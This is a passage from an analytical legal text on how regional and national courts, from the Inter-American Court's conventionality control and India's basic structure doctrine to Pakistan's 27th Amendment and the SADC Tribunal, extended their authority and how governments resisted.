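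Article 63 supports an order to undo a law's consequences, but Article 2 seems to leave the repeal to the state. Nobody raised this point in court, because the new government also considered the amnesty an obstacle. The government objected later, when the victims' representatives claimed that the ruling covered every case under the amnesty laws. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights held in *Barrios Altos Case* (2001), a September judgment interpreting the first one, that enacting such a law is itself a violation, so the ruling had general effects.

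Formally, those effects were limited to Peru. But in 2005 Argentina's Supreme Court relied on *Barrios Altos* when it struck down the laws that had shielded Argentine officers from prosecution. The Inter-American Court had not yet told any judge outside Peru to do so.

### Almonacid Arellano

Luis Almonacid Arellano, a Chilean teacher, trade unionist and Communist, died on 17 September 1973, days after Augusto Pinochet's coup, from wounds inflicted by police. A 1978 decree granted amnesty for crimes committed since the coup. When his widow had the case reopened in the 1990s, the military courts took it over and applied the decree. They reasoned that Chile had ratified the Convention only in 1990, so it could not take away a benefit the suspects already had.

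In September 2006 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled that the murder was part of a systematic attack on civilians and so was already a crime against humanity in 1973, and that states could not grant amnesty for such crimes. Chile did not defend the decree, and its courts had applied it less and less since 1998. The Court welcomed this but considered it insufficient, because judges could apply the decree again while it remained in force.

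The Court then said that judges must normally apply the law in force, but that when a state ratifies the Convention, its judges are bound too, as part of the state. If the legislature fails to repeal a law that conflicts with the Convention, judges must not apply it. The Court called this "a sort of 'conventionality control'", a term that one of its judges, Sergio García Ramírez, had used in a separate opinion in 2003. It added that national judges must also take into account the Court's interpretation of the Convention, because the Court is its "ultimate interpreter".

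The Convention supports the first part of this reasoning fairly well. Article 1 obliges states to ensure the rights, and a state acts through its courts as well as its parliament. This shows that Chile was responsible, but not which Chilean body had to cure the breach. The European Court had to fill the same gap in *Costa*. Article 2 refers to constitutional processes, which suggests that each state decides which body must act. Since 2005, only Chile's Constitutional Tribunal had been able to declare a statute inapplicable for breaching the constitution.

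The Court's claim to be the Convention's ultimate interpreter has a weaker basis. Article 62 gives it jurisdiction over the Convention's interpretation, but only in cases submitted to it, and Article 33 gives both the Commission and the Court competence over compliance with the Convention. The Court's best argument is the practical one that no other body can give a final interpretation. Requiring judges to take its interpretation into account is also less demanding than requiring them to follow it.

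### Every judge, without being asked

Two months later the Court dropped any suggestion that a litigant had to raise the Convention. Loyola Law School's *Dismissed Congressional Employees (Aguado Alfaro et al.) v. Peru* records that Fujimori's government had dismissed 1,110 congressional officials on 31 December 1992, 257 of whom were the subject of the case. A decree barred the dismissed officials from seeking *amparo*, a fast court remedy for rights violations. In its pleadings, which the Court (Corte IDH) reproduces, Peru argued that a judge would have disregarded the decree as unconstitutional if the workers had sued in time.

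The Court held that judges must check whether domestic law is compatible with the Convention as well as the constitution, even if no party asks them to. Article 25 guarantees an effective remedy, which would be less effective if it depended on a lawyer raising the treaty. But no article regulates which points judges must raise on their own, and the Court added that judges must act within their own powers and procedural rules.

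The qualification can be read in two ways. On the first reading, a judge who cannot set aside statutes under national law need not do so under the Convention either. Conventionality control then leaves each constitution's allocation of judicial power unchanged, and the judge need only interpret statutes compatibly with the treaty where possible. On the second, the duty overrides national limits on the judge's powers, so an international court has redistributed judicial power inside each state. Governments and constitutional courts find the first reading much easier to accept.

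*Cabrera García and Montiel Flores v. Mexico* (2010), about two environmental activists whom Mexican soldiers had detained and mistreated, extended the duty to judges and bodies involved in the administration of justice "at every level". The Court has repeated this wording ever since, as a later passage in the case-law collection of the Center for Justice and International Law (CEJIL) shows. The Court kept the qualification about powers and procedure.

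The Court also began to cite national courts as authority for its own status. In another passage that CEJIL collected, it cites decisions from Costa Rica in 1995, Bolivia in 2010 and Peru. The Costa Rican decision came eleven years before *Almonacid*, so the doctrine partly generalised what some national judges already accepted. But the selection favours courts that agreed.

Carnota (2024), in *The Inter-American Court of Human Rights and Conventionality Control*, compares the doctrine to *Marbury v. Madison*, the 1803 case in which the US Supreme Court claimed the power to review statutes under the constitution. In both, no clause granted the power, so judges derived it from the nature of a higher law. But the Supreme Court claimed the power for its own country's courts, while the Inter-American Court assigned a duty to judges appointed under national constitutions.

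### Gelman and the states outside the case

In 1976 Argentine and Uruguayan agents abducted María Claudia García de Gelman, who was pregnant, in Buenos Aires and took her to Montevideo. She disappeared after giving birth, and a Uruguayan policeman's family raised her daughter, Macarena. Uruguay's 1986 Expiry Law blocked prosecutions. Uruguayans voted to keep the law in 1989, and a proposal to annul it failed in a 2009 vote. In 2011 the Court held that the law had no legal effect and that majority support could not change this.

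Uruguay's parliament removed the obstacle to prosecution that October. On 22 February 2013 the Supreme Court of Justice declared the new law's main provisions unconstitutional because they applied criminal law retroactively.

The Inter-American Court responded on 20 March, in an order on Uruguay's compliance. It distinguished two forms of conventionality control. A state that was party to a case must carry out the whole judgment, and its judges may not reopen the question. Other states in the Convention must still apply the treaty in light of the Court's precedents.

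Article 68 is strong evidence against the second duty, since it limits the promise to comply to the parties to the case. Article 69 gives the Court slight support, because it requires every judgment to be sent to all the states that ratified the Convention, but it does not require those states to follow the judgment. A better argument for the duty is that it comes from the treaty, and the judgment only clarifies what the treaty requires. But a state can still disagree with the clarification unless the Court's reading is authoritative for every state, which the argument assumes without proving. The Appellate Body claimed similar authority with "cogent reasons", but it was instructing panels within its own system. The Inter-American Court was instructing the judges of each state, and several parties to the Convention, such as Jamaica, have never accepted its jurisdiction.

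In 2014 the Court added its advisory opinions to the materials national judges must consider, although Article 64 says only that states may "consult" the Court. IGSD (2026), a climate policy organisation, covers the binding force of these opinions in a memorandum on conventionality control. The issue has become more important since the Court published an opinion on the climate emergency in July 2025. Advisory opinions have already changed domestic law. After a 2017 opinion requested by Costa Rica, that country's constitutional judges opened marriage to same-sex couples, and Ecuador's did the same in 2019.

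### Mexico and Colombia

Mexico began to adopt conventionality control after the Inter-American Court found it responsible in 2009 for the army's forced disappearance of Rosendo Radilla in 1974. In June 2011 Mexico amended its constitution to give human rights in treaties constitutional standing, and in July its Supreme Court instructed all judges to disregard laws that conflicted with those rights. Until then only federal judges could disregard such laws. The Supreme Court treated judgments against Mexico as binding and the Inter-American Court's other judgments as guidance.

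In September 2013 Mexico's Supreme Court went further and accepted all the Inter-American Court's case law as binding on Mexican judges where it favours the individual. It also decided that an express restriction in the Mexican constitution prevails over a treaty right. The two rules conflicted over automatic pre-trial detention, which the constitution requires for a list of crimes. In 2023 the Inter-American Court ordered Mexico to change its law on this, including the constitution. In December 2024 Mexico instead added crimes to the list and forbade judges to use interpretation to avoid applying it. Mexico's judges had accepted the doctrine only within limits set by their own constitution, as Germany's judges had accepted the primacy of EU law.

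Colombia's constitution tells judges to interpret rights in accordance with human rights treaties. Its Constitutional Court used Inter-American rulings in 2006 to tighten a lenient sentencing law for paramilitaries. In 2017 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, relied on the Convention to annul the removal of Gustavo Petro as mayor of Bogotá. An official called the procurator had dismissed him, but Article 23 allows restrictions on political rights after sentencing by a competent court "in criminal proceedings". The Inter-American Court agreed in 2020. But in 2023 the Constitutional Court did less than the Inter-American Court had asked, letting the procurator keep the power to punish elected officials provided that an administrative court reviewed the decision.

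In Chile, the doctrine has entered judicial training. *Control de convencionalidad como herramienta de protección de Derechos Humanos* (Díaz and Díaz, 2026) is a course text on it for the country's Judicial Academy, aimed at judges' daily work.

### Three refusals

The Uruguayan judgment of 2013 set the ban on retroactive punishment, which Article 9 of the Convention also contains, against the duty to punish. It did not reject the Court altogether. The one dissenting judge, Ricardo Pérez Manrique, later became president of the Inter-American Court.

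In 2013 a ruling by the Dominican Republic's Constitutional Tribunal deprived many people of Haitian descent of their nationality. The Inter-American Court found the ruling incompatible with the Convention in August 2014. On 4 November the Tribunal declared the country's 1999 acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction unconstitutional because Congress had never approved it. Article 62 requires only a declaration by the state, and the government had defended itself before the Court for years on the basis of that declaration. The Court still treats the country as subject to its jurisdiction because the government never denounced the Convention.

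Argentina's refusal is the most instructive of the three because its Supreme Court had been among the doctrine's earliest supporters. The magazine *Noticias* reported that President Carlos Menem had an unacknowledged son, and Argentine courts ordered its publishers, Jorge Fontevecchia and Héctor D'Amico, to pay him damages. In 2011 the Inter-American Court found that the judgment violated freedom of expression and told Argentina to deprive it of effect. Argentina's Supreme Court refused on 14 February 2017. It held that the Convention does not let the Inter-American Court revoke national judgments, which would make that court a further court of appeal, and that the Argentine constitution gives the Supreme Court the final say.

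Article 63 is broad enough to cover such an order, but it does not mention annulling judgments. In October the Inter-American Court rejected the Argentine reasoning but suggested that a note on the judgment might be enough. In December the Supreme Court added a note recording that its ruling was incompatible with the Convention. The note recognized the publishers' rights, and neither court gave up its position on whether the Inter-American Court could order a judgment annulled.

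### Withdrawal

Trinidad and Tobago denounced the Convention in May 1998, with effect a year later, because it wanted to carry out executions. Its highest court, the Privy Council in London, had ruled in a Jamaican case that holding prisoners on death row for more than about five years was inhuman, and petitions to the Commission used up part of that time. The Court continued to hear cases about events before the denunciation took effect, because Article 78 does not release a state from responsibility for them.

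Venezuela gave notice of its withdrawal from the American Convention in September 2012, after its own supreme court had declared several Inter-American judgments unenforceable. Its status became disputed in 2019, when the opposition-led National Assembly deposited a new ratification that President Nicolás Maduro's government did not recognise.

In April 2019, Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Paraguay issued a declaration asking the Inter-American bodies to respect national legal systems and leave states more discretion. They also pointed out that judgments bind only the parties to a case, which was a direct answer to *Gelman*. They did not threaten to withdraw, and their declaration could not amend the Convention. Under Article 76, amendments need ratification by two-thirds of the Convention's parties and bind only the states that ratify them.

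The following month Colombia asked the Court what obligations a state still has after denouncing the Convention. The Court answered in Advisory Opinion OC-26/20 of November 2020. Much of the opinion follows the Convention's text, under which obligations continue during the year of notice and the state must still carry out earlier judgments. The Court added that a state that leaves the Convention but stays in the OAS remains bound by the OAS Charter, the 1948 American Declaration of human rights and customary law, and that the Commission can still monitor it.

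Other parts of the opinion have less textual support. Article 78 lets a state denounce the Convention once it has been in force for five years, with a year's notice. The Court added that denunciation should follow a public and transparent national debate and use domestic procedures that match those for joining. It also called on other states to scrutinise withdrawals closely where democracy is under threat. These conditions make sense if the danger is a president trying to escape supervision, as Fujimori did. But the Court was also interpreting the rules for leaving its own jurisdiction, and its interpretation makes leaving harder. The opinion cannot force a government to stay, but it can give domestic judges and opposition parties a legal argument against withdrawal.

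### How far states comply

The Court monitors compliance with its own judgments, although the Convention assigns it only an annual report to the General Assembly. In 2003 Panama objected that supervision was a political task. The Court held that the power was inherent in its judicial function, since it could not report non-compliance without examining it. Its supervision orders form an unusually detailed record of compliance.

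Fernando Basch and colleagues (2010) counted 462 remedies from Inter-American decisions and settlements between June 2001 and June 2006. States had fully complied with 36 per cent of them, partly complied with 14 per cent and not complied with 50 per cent. The sample includes settlements and the Commission's recommendations, so these figures don't measure compliance with the Court alone. States paid money much more often than they punished perpetrators. Alexandra Huneeus (2011) classified the Court's orders by which part of the state had to act and found that compliance dropped sharply when judges or prosecutors had to cooperate as well as the executive. Through conventionality control, the Court tries to enlist the same officials who most often fail to carry out its orders.

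Neither count measures the doctrine's effect. A judge in Mexico who disregards a statute because of a ruling against Peru is not complying with any order, so the figures do not include that decision. The Court can therefore have considerable interpretive authority even if states comply poorly in individual cases.

### Peru after Barrios Altos

According to a text in CEJIL's collection, Peru generally accepted from March 2001 that the amnesty laws were incompatible with the Convention. In 2009 its Supreme Court judges convicted Fujimori over Barrios Altos and another massacre and sentenced him to 25 years in prison. In December 2023 the Constitutional Tribunal ordered his release under an earlier pardon, and the government freed him even though the Inter-American Court had told it to wait.

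Congress then returned to the subject of the first judgment. A law of August 2024 barred prosecution for crimes against humanity committed before July 2002. In July 2025, as Congress completed a new amnesty for soldiers, police and members of self-defence committees accused over the conflict of 1980 to 2000, the Inter-American Court's president ordered Peru to suspend it. President Dina Boluarte rejected the order as interference and signed the amnesty on 13 August 2025. Some politicians wanted Peru to withdraw from the Convention, but it was still a party when it enacted both laws, so it defied the Court's best-known ruling while remaining under the Court's jurisdiction.

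The 2001 judgment nonetheless gave Peruvian judges a reason to resist the 2024 law. Several courts refused to apply it because it conflicted with the Convention, just as Saquicuray had refused to apply the 1995 amnesty. Unlike her, they could cite a line of Inter-American rulings that required judges to do so.

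## Courts that limit the power to amend: the basic structure doctrine

The Inter-American Court held that states' amnesties had no legal effect, but it never limited their power to amend the Convention. Several national courts have limited the power to amend their own constitutions. A constitution is not an agreement between governments, but like a treaty it is an incomplete text that a court enforces. Treaties are usually so hard to amend that amendment poses little threat to an international court's rulings. In India, however, a parliament with a large majority could amend the constitution soon after a ruling it disliked, and for two decades it often did. In 1973 the Indian Supreme Court held that Parliament could not alter the constitution's basic structure. Because judges would decide what that structure was, Parliament could no longer rely on amendments to reverse the Court's rulings.

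### From Golaknath to Kesavananda

India's constitution of 1950 has a chapter of fundamental rights, and Article 13(2) forbids the state to make any law that takes them away or abridges them. Article 368 put no subject off limits to amendment. An amendment needed the support of two-thirds of the members voting in each house of Parliament, who also had to be a majority of that house's total membership. Some changes also needed the consent of half the state legislatures.

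The early conflicts were about land. After courts struck down laws that broke up large estates, India's Parliament amended the constitution in 1951 to create the Ninth Schedule, a list of statutes that nobody could challenge for breaching fundamental rights. The Supreme Court upheld that amendment the same year, and in 1965 it upheld a later extension of the list. A landowning family in Punjab, the Golaknaths, challenged a 1953 law that limited their holdings, along with the 1964 amendment that had put it on the list. In *I. C. Golaknath & Ors. vs. State of Punjab & Anrs* (1967), the Supreme Court held by six votes to five that Parliament could not abridge fundamental rights even by amendment.

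Five of the six judges held that Article 368 set out only the procedure for amendment, and found the power to amend in Parliament's general power to legislate. An amendment was therefore a "law", and Article 13(2) applied to it. The sixth, Justice Hidayatullah, thought the amending power was separate from the power to legislate but agreed about Article 13(2). Voiding the earlier amendments would have undone years of land reform, so the judges borrowed prospective overruling from American courts, under which a new ruling governs only the future. The earlier amendments stood, and the family lost. The judges left open whether Parliament could change the constitution's "fundamental structure", and suggested that it could call a constituent assembly if it needed to cut back the rights.

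Indira Gandhi's government won a large majority in 1971, and Parliament reversed *Golaknath* that year. The 24th Amendment declared that Article 13 did not apply to constitutional amendments. The 25th shielded certain laws that redistributed property, and the 29th added Kerala's new land laws to the Ninth Schedule. Kesavananda Bharati, the head of a Hindu monastery in Kerala, had sued over the state's land reform in March 1970, and his case grew to cover all three amendments. On 24 April 1973 a bench of 13 judges ruled seven to six that Parliament could not amend the constitution's basic structure, as The Quint reports.

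Six judges would have let Parliament amend anything, while six others thought the amending power had implied limits that also protected the core of the fundamental rights. Justice H. R. Khanna cast the deciding vote. He held that Parliament could amend any article, including those on fundamental rights, but could not destroy the constitution's basic structure, because amending a constitution means that the old one survives in a changed form.

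The Court gave the government most of what it wanted. It overruled *Golaknath*, upheld the 24th Amendment and struck down only the part of the 25th that stopped judges from checking whether a protected law really served its stated purpose. The majority disagreed about what the basic structure contained, which left later judges room to add features. Chief Justice S. M. Sikri named the supremacy of the constitution, republican and democratic government, secularism, the separation of powers and federalism, while other judges gave different lists.

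A day after the judgment, the government passed over the three most senior judges, all from the majority, and made a dissenter, A. N. Ray, Chief Justice. In 1975, after a High Court annulled Indira Gandhi's election to Parliament, an amendment barred courts from reviewing the prime minister's election. The Supreme Court struck down that clause in November, though it upheld her election. Four of the five judges had dissented from the 1973 ruling, but they applied it as binding precedent. The same month, Ray assembled 13 judges to reconsider the doctrine, then dissolved the bench after two days.

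### The 42nd Amendment and Minerva Mills

In 1976 Parliament tried to settle the matter with the 42nd Amendment, which added two clauses to Article 368. One barred every court from questioning an amendment on any ground, and the other declared that there was "no limitation whatever" on Parliament's power to amend. The owners of Minerva Mills, a textile company that the government had nationalised, challenged the clauses.

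In *Minerva Mills Ltd. & Ors. vs. Union of India & Ors* (1980), the government objected that the question was academic. The Supreme Court of India accepted that it did not normally decide academic questions, but thought this one important enough to settle. It held that the constitution gave Parliament only a limited power to amend, and that Parliament could not use that power to make it unlimited. The second clause, which tried to do so, was therefore void. Chief Justice Y. V. Chandrachud, who had been one of the six dissenters in 1973, wrote for the majority that "the power to destroy is not a power to amend." The Court added that the limits on amendment were themselves a basic feature of the constitution. It also struck down the clause against judicial review, because without review Parliament could destroy the constitution's identity by amendment and then use that amendment to protect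 ordinary laws.

In August 1980 a member of the Rajya Sabha (1980), Parliament's upper house, asked whether the government would nullify the judgment. The law minister replied that all the judges had agreed on the two clauses, although they had divided on another part of the amendment. Parliament could have passed the clauses again, but the same Court would have tested them against the same doctrine. The Ministry of External Affairs' official text of *The Constitution of India* still includes both clauses, with a footnote recording that the Supreme Court declared them invalid. In 2007 the Supreme Court of India extended the doctrine to the Ninth Schedule, opening to review the laws that Parliament had added to that list after 24 April 1973.

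### The commission for appointing judges

India's original constitution required the president to appoint Supreme Court judges after "consultation" with the Chief Justice. B. R. Ambedkar, who chaired the drafting committee, had rejected a proposal to require the Chief Justice's agreement because it would have amounted to a veto. In 1993 the Supreme Court held that the judges' view had to prevail, and gave the choice to a collegium of senior judges. The Court had expanded its own authority through interpretation, and Parliament left this arrangement in place until 2014.

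That year the 99th Amendment replaced the collegium with a commission of six: the Chief Justice, two other senior judges, the law minister and two eminent persons. Under the accompanying statute, any two members could block a candidate. Parliament passed the amendment almost without opposition, and more than half of the states ratified it. In October 2015 the Supreme Court struck it down by four votes to one. According to the summary in SCC Online's *2016 SCC Vol. 5 May 28, 2016 Part 1* (2016), the argument narrowed from judicial independence, which was part of the basic structure, to the appointment of judges, which was an integral part of independence, and then to the judges' primacy in appointments, which was also part of the basic structure.

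The first two steps are persuasive, since the events of 1973 had shown what a government could do with appointments. The third is much weaker, because the Court had established judicial primacy itself, in a 1993 ruling, and now held that no amendment could remove it. Justice Jasti Chelameswar, in dissent, did not accept that judicial independence required this primacy. The majority admitted that the collegium had faults, and according to PRS's *Rethinking judicial appointments*, the Court planned its own hearings on how to improve it.

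### Written and inferred limits

Many constitutions expressly protect some provisions from amendment. Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law protects human dignity, democracy and the federal system, and France and Italy protect their republican form of government. The legal scholar Yaniv Roznai found such clauses in 17 per cent of constitutions adopted between 1789 and 1944 and in more than half of those adopted between 1989 and 2013. Courts still have to interpret these clauses, but the drafters chose what to protect. In India, judges decided both that the amending power had limits and what those limits covered.

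Article 241 of Colombia's 1991 constitution lets the Constitutional Court review amendments only for errors of procedure. In 2003 the court nonetheless claimed the power to review their content. It reasoned that a body acting without competence commits a procedural error, and that Congress is competent to reform the constitution but not to replace it with a different one. Under this substitution test, the judges identify an element that defines the constitution and ask whether the amendment replaces that element with an opposing one. In 2005 they let President Álvaro Uribe stand for a second consecutive term. In February 2010 they stopped a referendum on a third, citing both procedural violations and substitution, and he accepted the ruling. The court has also used the test when the threat was less obvious. In 2016 it struck down an amendment that would have created a new commission to investigate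 senior judges, including the court's own members.

Bangladesh's Supreme Court adopted the Indian doctrine in 1989, when it voided an amendment that split the High Court into regional benches. In 2011 Parliament wrote the idea into the constitution through a new Article 7B, which made a long list of provisions unamendable. The High Court declared Article 7B void in December 2024. The Supreme Court's rulings on caretaker governments, which ran the country during elections, suggest that the doctrine can do little to constrain the judges who apply it. In 2011 the court ruled the amendment providing for them unconstitutional because it let unelected people govern. In November 2025 it reversed that ruling and restored the system for later elections.

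Kenya's Supreme Court declined to claim this power. President Uhuru Kenyatta had backed a package of amendments, known as the Building Bridges Initiative, that would have added a prime minister and more constituencies. The High Court stopped it in 2021, holding that changing the basic structure required civic education, public participation, a constituent assembly and a referendum, a sequence that does not appear in the constitution. On 31 March 2022 the Supreme Court rejected the doctrine, reasoning that the text already protects the most important matters by requiring a referendum to change them. It still blocked the package by enforcing a written rule, because the president had launched it through a procedure reserved for ordinary citizens.

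Israel has neither a complete constitution nor a general procedure for amending one. Its parliament, the Knesset, passes Basic Laws with constitutional rank, mostly by simple majority. In July 2023 it amended one to stop courts from striking down ministers' decisions as unreasonable. On 1 January 2024 the Supreme Court voided the amendment by eight votes to seven, and 12 of the 15 judges held that the court could review Basic Laws in extreme cases. The judges argued that the Knesset could not deny Israel's character as a Jewish and democratic state. This argument had little textual support, but the need for a check was greater than in Kenya, because a bare majority could otherwise change any constitutional rule.

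The 1982 constitution of Honduras barred former presidents from holding the office again, made the ban unamendable, and, in Article 239, stripped officials of their posts for proposing to change it. On 22 April 2015 the Constitutional Chamber of the Supreme Court held these provisions inapplicable because they violated free expression and political rights, including rights under the American Convention. Congress had dismissed four of the chamber's five judges in December 2012, when Juan Orlando Hernández was president of Congress. By 2015 he was president of the country, and he won a disputed second term in 2017. The Inter-American Court rejected the underlying argument in a 2021 advisory opinion, holding that indefinite re-election is not a human right.

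### Pakistan's 27th Amendment

Article 239 of Pakistan's constitution had barred courts from questioning amendments since 1985, in words close to India's 1976 clauses. The Supreme Court still claimed that power in August 2015, when it reviewed the 21st Amendment, which let military courts try civilians for terrorism, and parts of the 18th, which had changed judicial appointments. It upheld the 21st by 11 votes to 6 and dismissed the challenge to the 18th by 14 to 3, according to Ajith (2015) in *Pak SC upholds setting up of military courts to try civilians*. But 13 of the 17 judges, including eight who upheld the amendments, agreed that the court could strike down an amendment that violated the constitution's "salient features". Mir points out in *Saying not what the Constitution is ... but what it should be* that this was the first time a majority of the court had claimed such a power.

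Modi (2019) compares *District Bar Association, Rawalpindi v. Federation of Pakistan* to *Marbury v. Madison* because the judges gave the government the result it wanted while making room for their own power. Having won, Pakistan's government had little reason to fight the principle, much like the European governments after *Costa*.

Parliament did fight the 2015 ruling ten years later. The government introduced the 27th Amendment on 8 November 2025, the day the cabinet approved it, and ConstitutionNet's *Shifting the Scales* notes that many members complained they had not seen the full draft beforehand. The president signed it on 13 November. The new Article 239(5), published in the Gazette of Pakistan's *Constitution (Twenty-seventh Amendment) Act, 2025* (2025), denies every court jurisdiction over any amendment, notwithstanding "any judgment of any court", a phrase that targets the 2015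 ruling.

The amendment also created a Federal Constitutional Court, moved constitutional cases to it, and deleted the article under which people could bring such cases directly to the Supreme Court. The Supreme Court must follow the new court's rulings, but the new court is not bound by the Supreme Court's. On the prime minister's advice, the president chose the new court's first chief justice and, after consulting that chief justice, its first judges. Any Supreme Court judge who refuses a seat on it is treated as having retired. The International Commission of Jurists' *Pakistan* (2025) called the amendment a flagrant attack on judicial independence.

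Four judges of the Islamabad High Court drafted a challenge to Pakistan's 27th Amendment, which created the Federal Constitutional Court, and sent it to the Supreme Court. Officials there turned it away and told them to try the new court, according to Dawn's *SC ‘turns away’ judges’ petition against 27th Amendment* (2025). The judges had argued that the new court could not "judge its own birth". A lawyer then asked that court to strike down the amendment, as Dawn's *Federal Constitutional Court moved against law that created it* reports. In August 2026 the Supreme Court's registrar returned another challenge for the same reason as the judges' petition, according to APP's *SC Registrar’s Office returns petition challenging 27th Constitutional Amendment*.

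As of early November 2026, the new court does not appear to have ruled on the amendment's validity. If it struck down the whole amendment, it would abolish itself. It also has no duty to follow the 2015 ruling. In a judgment on another matter, it described Supreme Court decisions as merely persuasive (Malik 2026, *FCC reasserts its status as apex court*). The Supreme Court had insisted that the two were "coordinate courts", neither subordinate to the other (Geo News, *SC, FCC have distinct jurisdictions, neither is subordinate, rules Supreme Court*).

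India's Parliament changed the constitution's wording in 1976 but left the same Court to interpret it, and the Court held the new clauses void. Pakistan's Parliament changed both the wording and the interpreter. In Dawn's *Plea seeks return of military trial appeals to Supreme Court*, the Lahore High Court Bar Association concludes that Parliament could replace the constitutional forum whenever it liked and so protect any amendment from review.

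### The case for limits and the objections

Roznai gives the fullest defence of inferred limits in *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017). He distinguishes the people's original power to make a constitution from the power to amend it, which the constitution delegates to a legislature or another body. He argues that a delegate holds power on behalf of someone else and so cannot use it to destroy the constitution that grants it, even where the text states no limits. He also thinks courts should defer more to amendments that involve the people directly, for example through a constituent assembly, than to those passed by an ordinary legislative majority.

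Calling the amending power "delegated" does not show how much power the people delegated. *Minerva Mills* is valid only if Parliament's power was limited from the start, but the original Article 368 contained no limit on subject matter. The Court took that premise from *Kesavananda*, the ruling Parliament was trying to reverse. Defenders of the ruling can fairly reply that Parliament's position was just as circular, since it used the amending power to declare that power unlimited, but this shows only that neither side could prove its case from the text. Judges also hold delegated power, so by Roznai's logic theirs must have limits too. His answer is that the people can still make a new constitution. In India, however, the text provides no route to a constituent assembly, and judges would probably have to rule on whether any route was lawful.

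Critics also object that the doctrine makes judges rule on their own powers, as they did in India in 2015 and in Colombia in 2016. Some court has to hear challenges to judicial reforms, because otherwise a government could take over the courts by amendment, as the Pakistani judges feared. But this is a better reason for hearing those cases than for striking down the reforms. A court could protect judicial independence and still accept a commission in which judges have a strong voice.

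Captured courts are the hardest problem for Roznai's theory, which assumes that judges are more faithful to the constitution than the legislature is. In Honduras they were not. In the theory's defense, the Honduran chamber overrode a limit instead of enforcing one, and a captured court can misuse any doctrine. But such a court does more damage when no amendment can correct what it does. In Colombia, judges who were independent of the president used the same kind of power to stop him from extending his rule.

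### Opinion 1/91

The closest a treaty court has come to this claim is the European Court of Justice's Opinion 1/91 of 14 December 1991. The Community had negotiated an agreement with seven neighbouring states to create the European Economic Area, with a court in which European Court judges would sit alongside others. The European Court called the Treaty of Rome the "constitutional charter" of a Community based on the rule of law. It held that the proposed court conflicted with the Community's very foundations, because that court would interpret rules copied from the treaty and could influence how the European Court read the originals.

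The Commission had asked whether amending Article 238, which allowed association agreements, would solve the problem, and the Court said no. Some scholars read this answer as recognizing a European basic structure that even the member states could not change. It more plausibly meant only that amending Article 238 would not remove the proposed court's conflict with Article 164, which gave the European Court the task of ensuring that the law was observed. The Court did not consider what would happen if the states amended Article 164 itself. Nobody tested the point, because the negotiators dropped the joint court and the European Court approved a revised agreement in April 1992.

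The European Court has since reviewed one treaty amendment, in *Pringle* (2012), but it applied a limit written in the treaties. The governments had used a simplified procedure that may not increase the Union's powers, and the Court found that they had kept to that condition. It has never claimed that it could void an amendment adopted by the full procedure.

Roznai's argument would not help a treaty court much if it rejected an amendment. India's Parliament did not make the Indian constitution, so one can call it a delegate that exceeded its instructions. But when all the member states ratify an amendment to the European treaties, they are changing a text they wrote themselves. To reject the amendment, a court would have to claim that the treaty now belongs to someone else, perhaps the citizens whom the Court of Justice recognised as subjects of European law in *Van Gend en Loos*.

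## Regional courts whose expansive rulings did not win authority

Indian officials accepted the Supreme Court's ruling limiting Parliament's power to amend the constitution, even though ministers disliked it. Newer regional courts in Africa could not rely on such acceptance. Several interpreted their treaties almost as boldly as the European Court of Justice had, and governments ignored their rulings, changed the courts' rules or withdrew. In South America, the Andean Tribunal of Justice had nearly the same powers as the European Court but rarely tried to extend them, and people routinely followed its rulings in one field of law.

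### Authority in fact

A treaty can give a court the right to rule, but others decide whether to act on its rulings. In *How Context Shapes the Authority of International Courts*, Alter, Helfer and Madsen (2016) use "de facto authority" for the authority a court has in practice over its audiences. An audience accepts that authority if it recognises an obligation to comply and takes meaningful steps towards giving the rulings full effect. A government does not meet this test if it calls a judgment binding but does nothing, or if its conduct only happens to match what the court ordered.

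A court's authority is narrow if only the parties to a case treat the ruling as binding, intermediate if officials, judges and potential litigants in similar cases also do, and extensive if lawyers, industries, campaigners and scholars also work with its rulings as law. A court can have wider authority without narrow authority. The United Kingdom refused to comply when the European Court of Human Rights ruled against it on prisoners' voting, but Ireland changed its own law after the ruling. A court can also have authority with one audience and none with another. The legal scholar James Gathii found that the East African Court of Justice had no authority among businesses, although the governments had intended it partly for them.

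Alter and colleagues test for de facto authority without considering why people comply or whether a court deserves obedience. This makes authority easier to observe, but the test is lenient. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to review the cases of 51 Mexicans on death row whose right to consular help it had violated. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply, but the US Supreme Court held that he had no power to order this. Most of the prisoners got no review, yet Bush's directive still counts under the framework as recognition of the International Court's authority.

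### Campbell v Zimbabwe

The Southern African Development Community (SADC), an economic bloc, had 15 members when its Tribunal heard its first major case. European donors had pressed for a credible way to settle disputes, and the drafters modelled the Tribunal on the European Court of Justice. Individuals could sue member states directly once they had exhausted domestic remedies.

In 2005 Zimbabwe amended its constitution to transfer listed farmland to the state. The amendment offered compensation only for improvements to the land and barred the courts from hearing challenges to the seizures. Michael Campbell, a white farmer, sued in Zimbabwe's Supreme Court, then went to the SADC Tribunal in October 2007, before the court had ruled. That December the Tribunal ordered Zimbabwe not to evict him while the case continued. Another 77 applicants joined him in March 2008. Supporters of President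 Robert Mugabe kidnapped and beat Campbell and his son-in-law.

The SADC Tribunal's *Campbell v. Zimbabwe* (2008), decided on 28 November, records two objections from Zimbabwe. The first was that Campbell had not exhausted his remedies at home. The Tribunal answered that the amendment had left him none, which Zimbabwe's Supreme Court had confirmed in February 2008. Zimbabwe's second objection was that the SADC Treaty stated principles but contained no standards for judging a member's conduct. It argued that because the members had written separate protocols on many subjects but none on human rights or land reform, judges who borrowed standards from other treaties would be legislating for them. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal later said in *Government of the Republic of Zimbabwe v Fick and Others* (2012) that Zimbabwe had raised only the first objection, but the Tribunal's judgment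 contradicts this.

The Tribunal rejected the second objection. Article 21(b) of its founding protocol required it to develop its own case law with regard to applicable treaties and the general principles of international law, and the judges read this as allowing them to look elsewhere when the SADC Treaty did not address a question. Article 4(c) of the treaty required members to act in accordance with "human rights, democracy and the rule of law", and the judges concluded that they had jurisdiction over any dispute about these principles.

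The second step is stronger than the first, because Article 4(c) does impose a duty and the Tribunal had jurisdiction over the treaty's interpretation and application. The first step relies on Article 21(b), which lists the law the judges may apply in cases they are entitled to hear but doesn't show that they were entitled to hear this one. The protocol's drafting history is mixed. An expert panel rejected putting human rights in the Tribunal's mandate but noted that SADC already had a more general human rights mandate. *Defending human rights and the rule of law by the SADC Tribunal* (Moyo, 2009) supports extending the Tribunal's findings but calls its reasoning on jurisdiction superficial.

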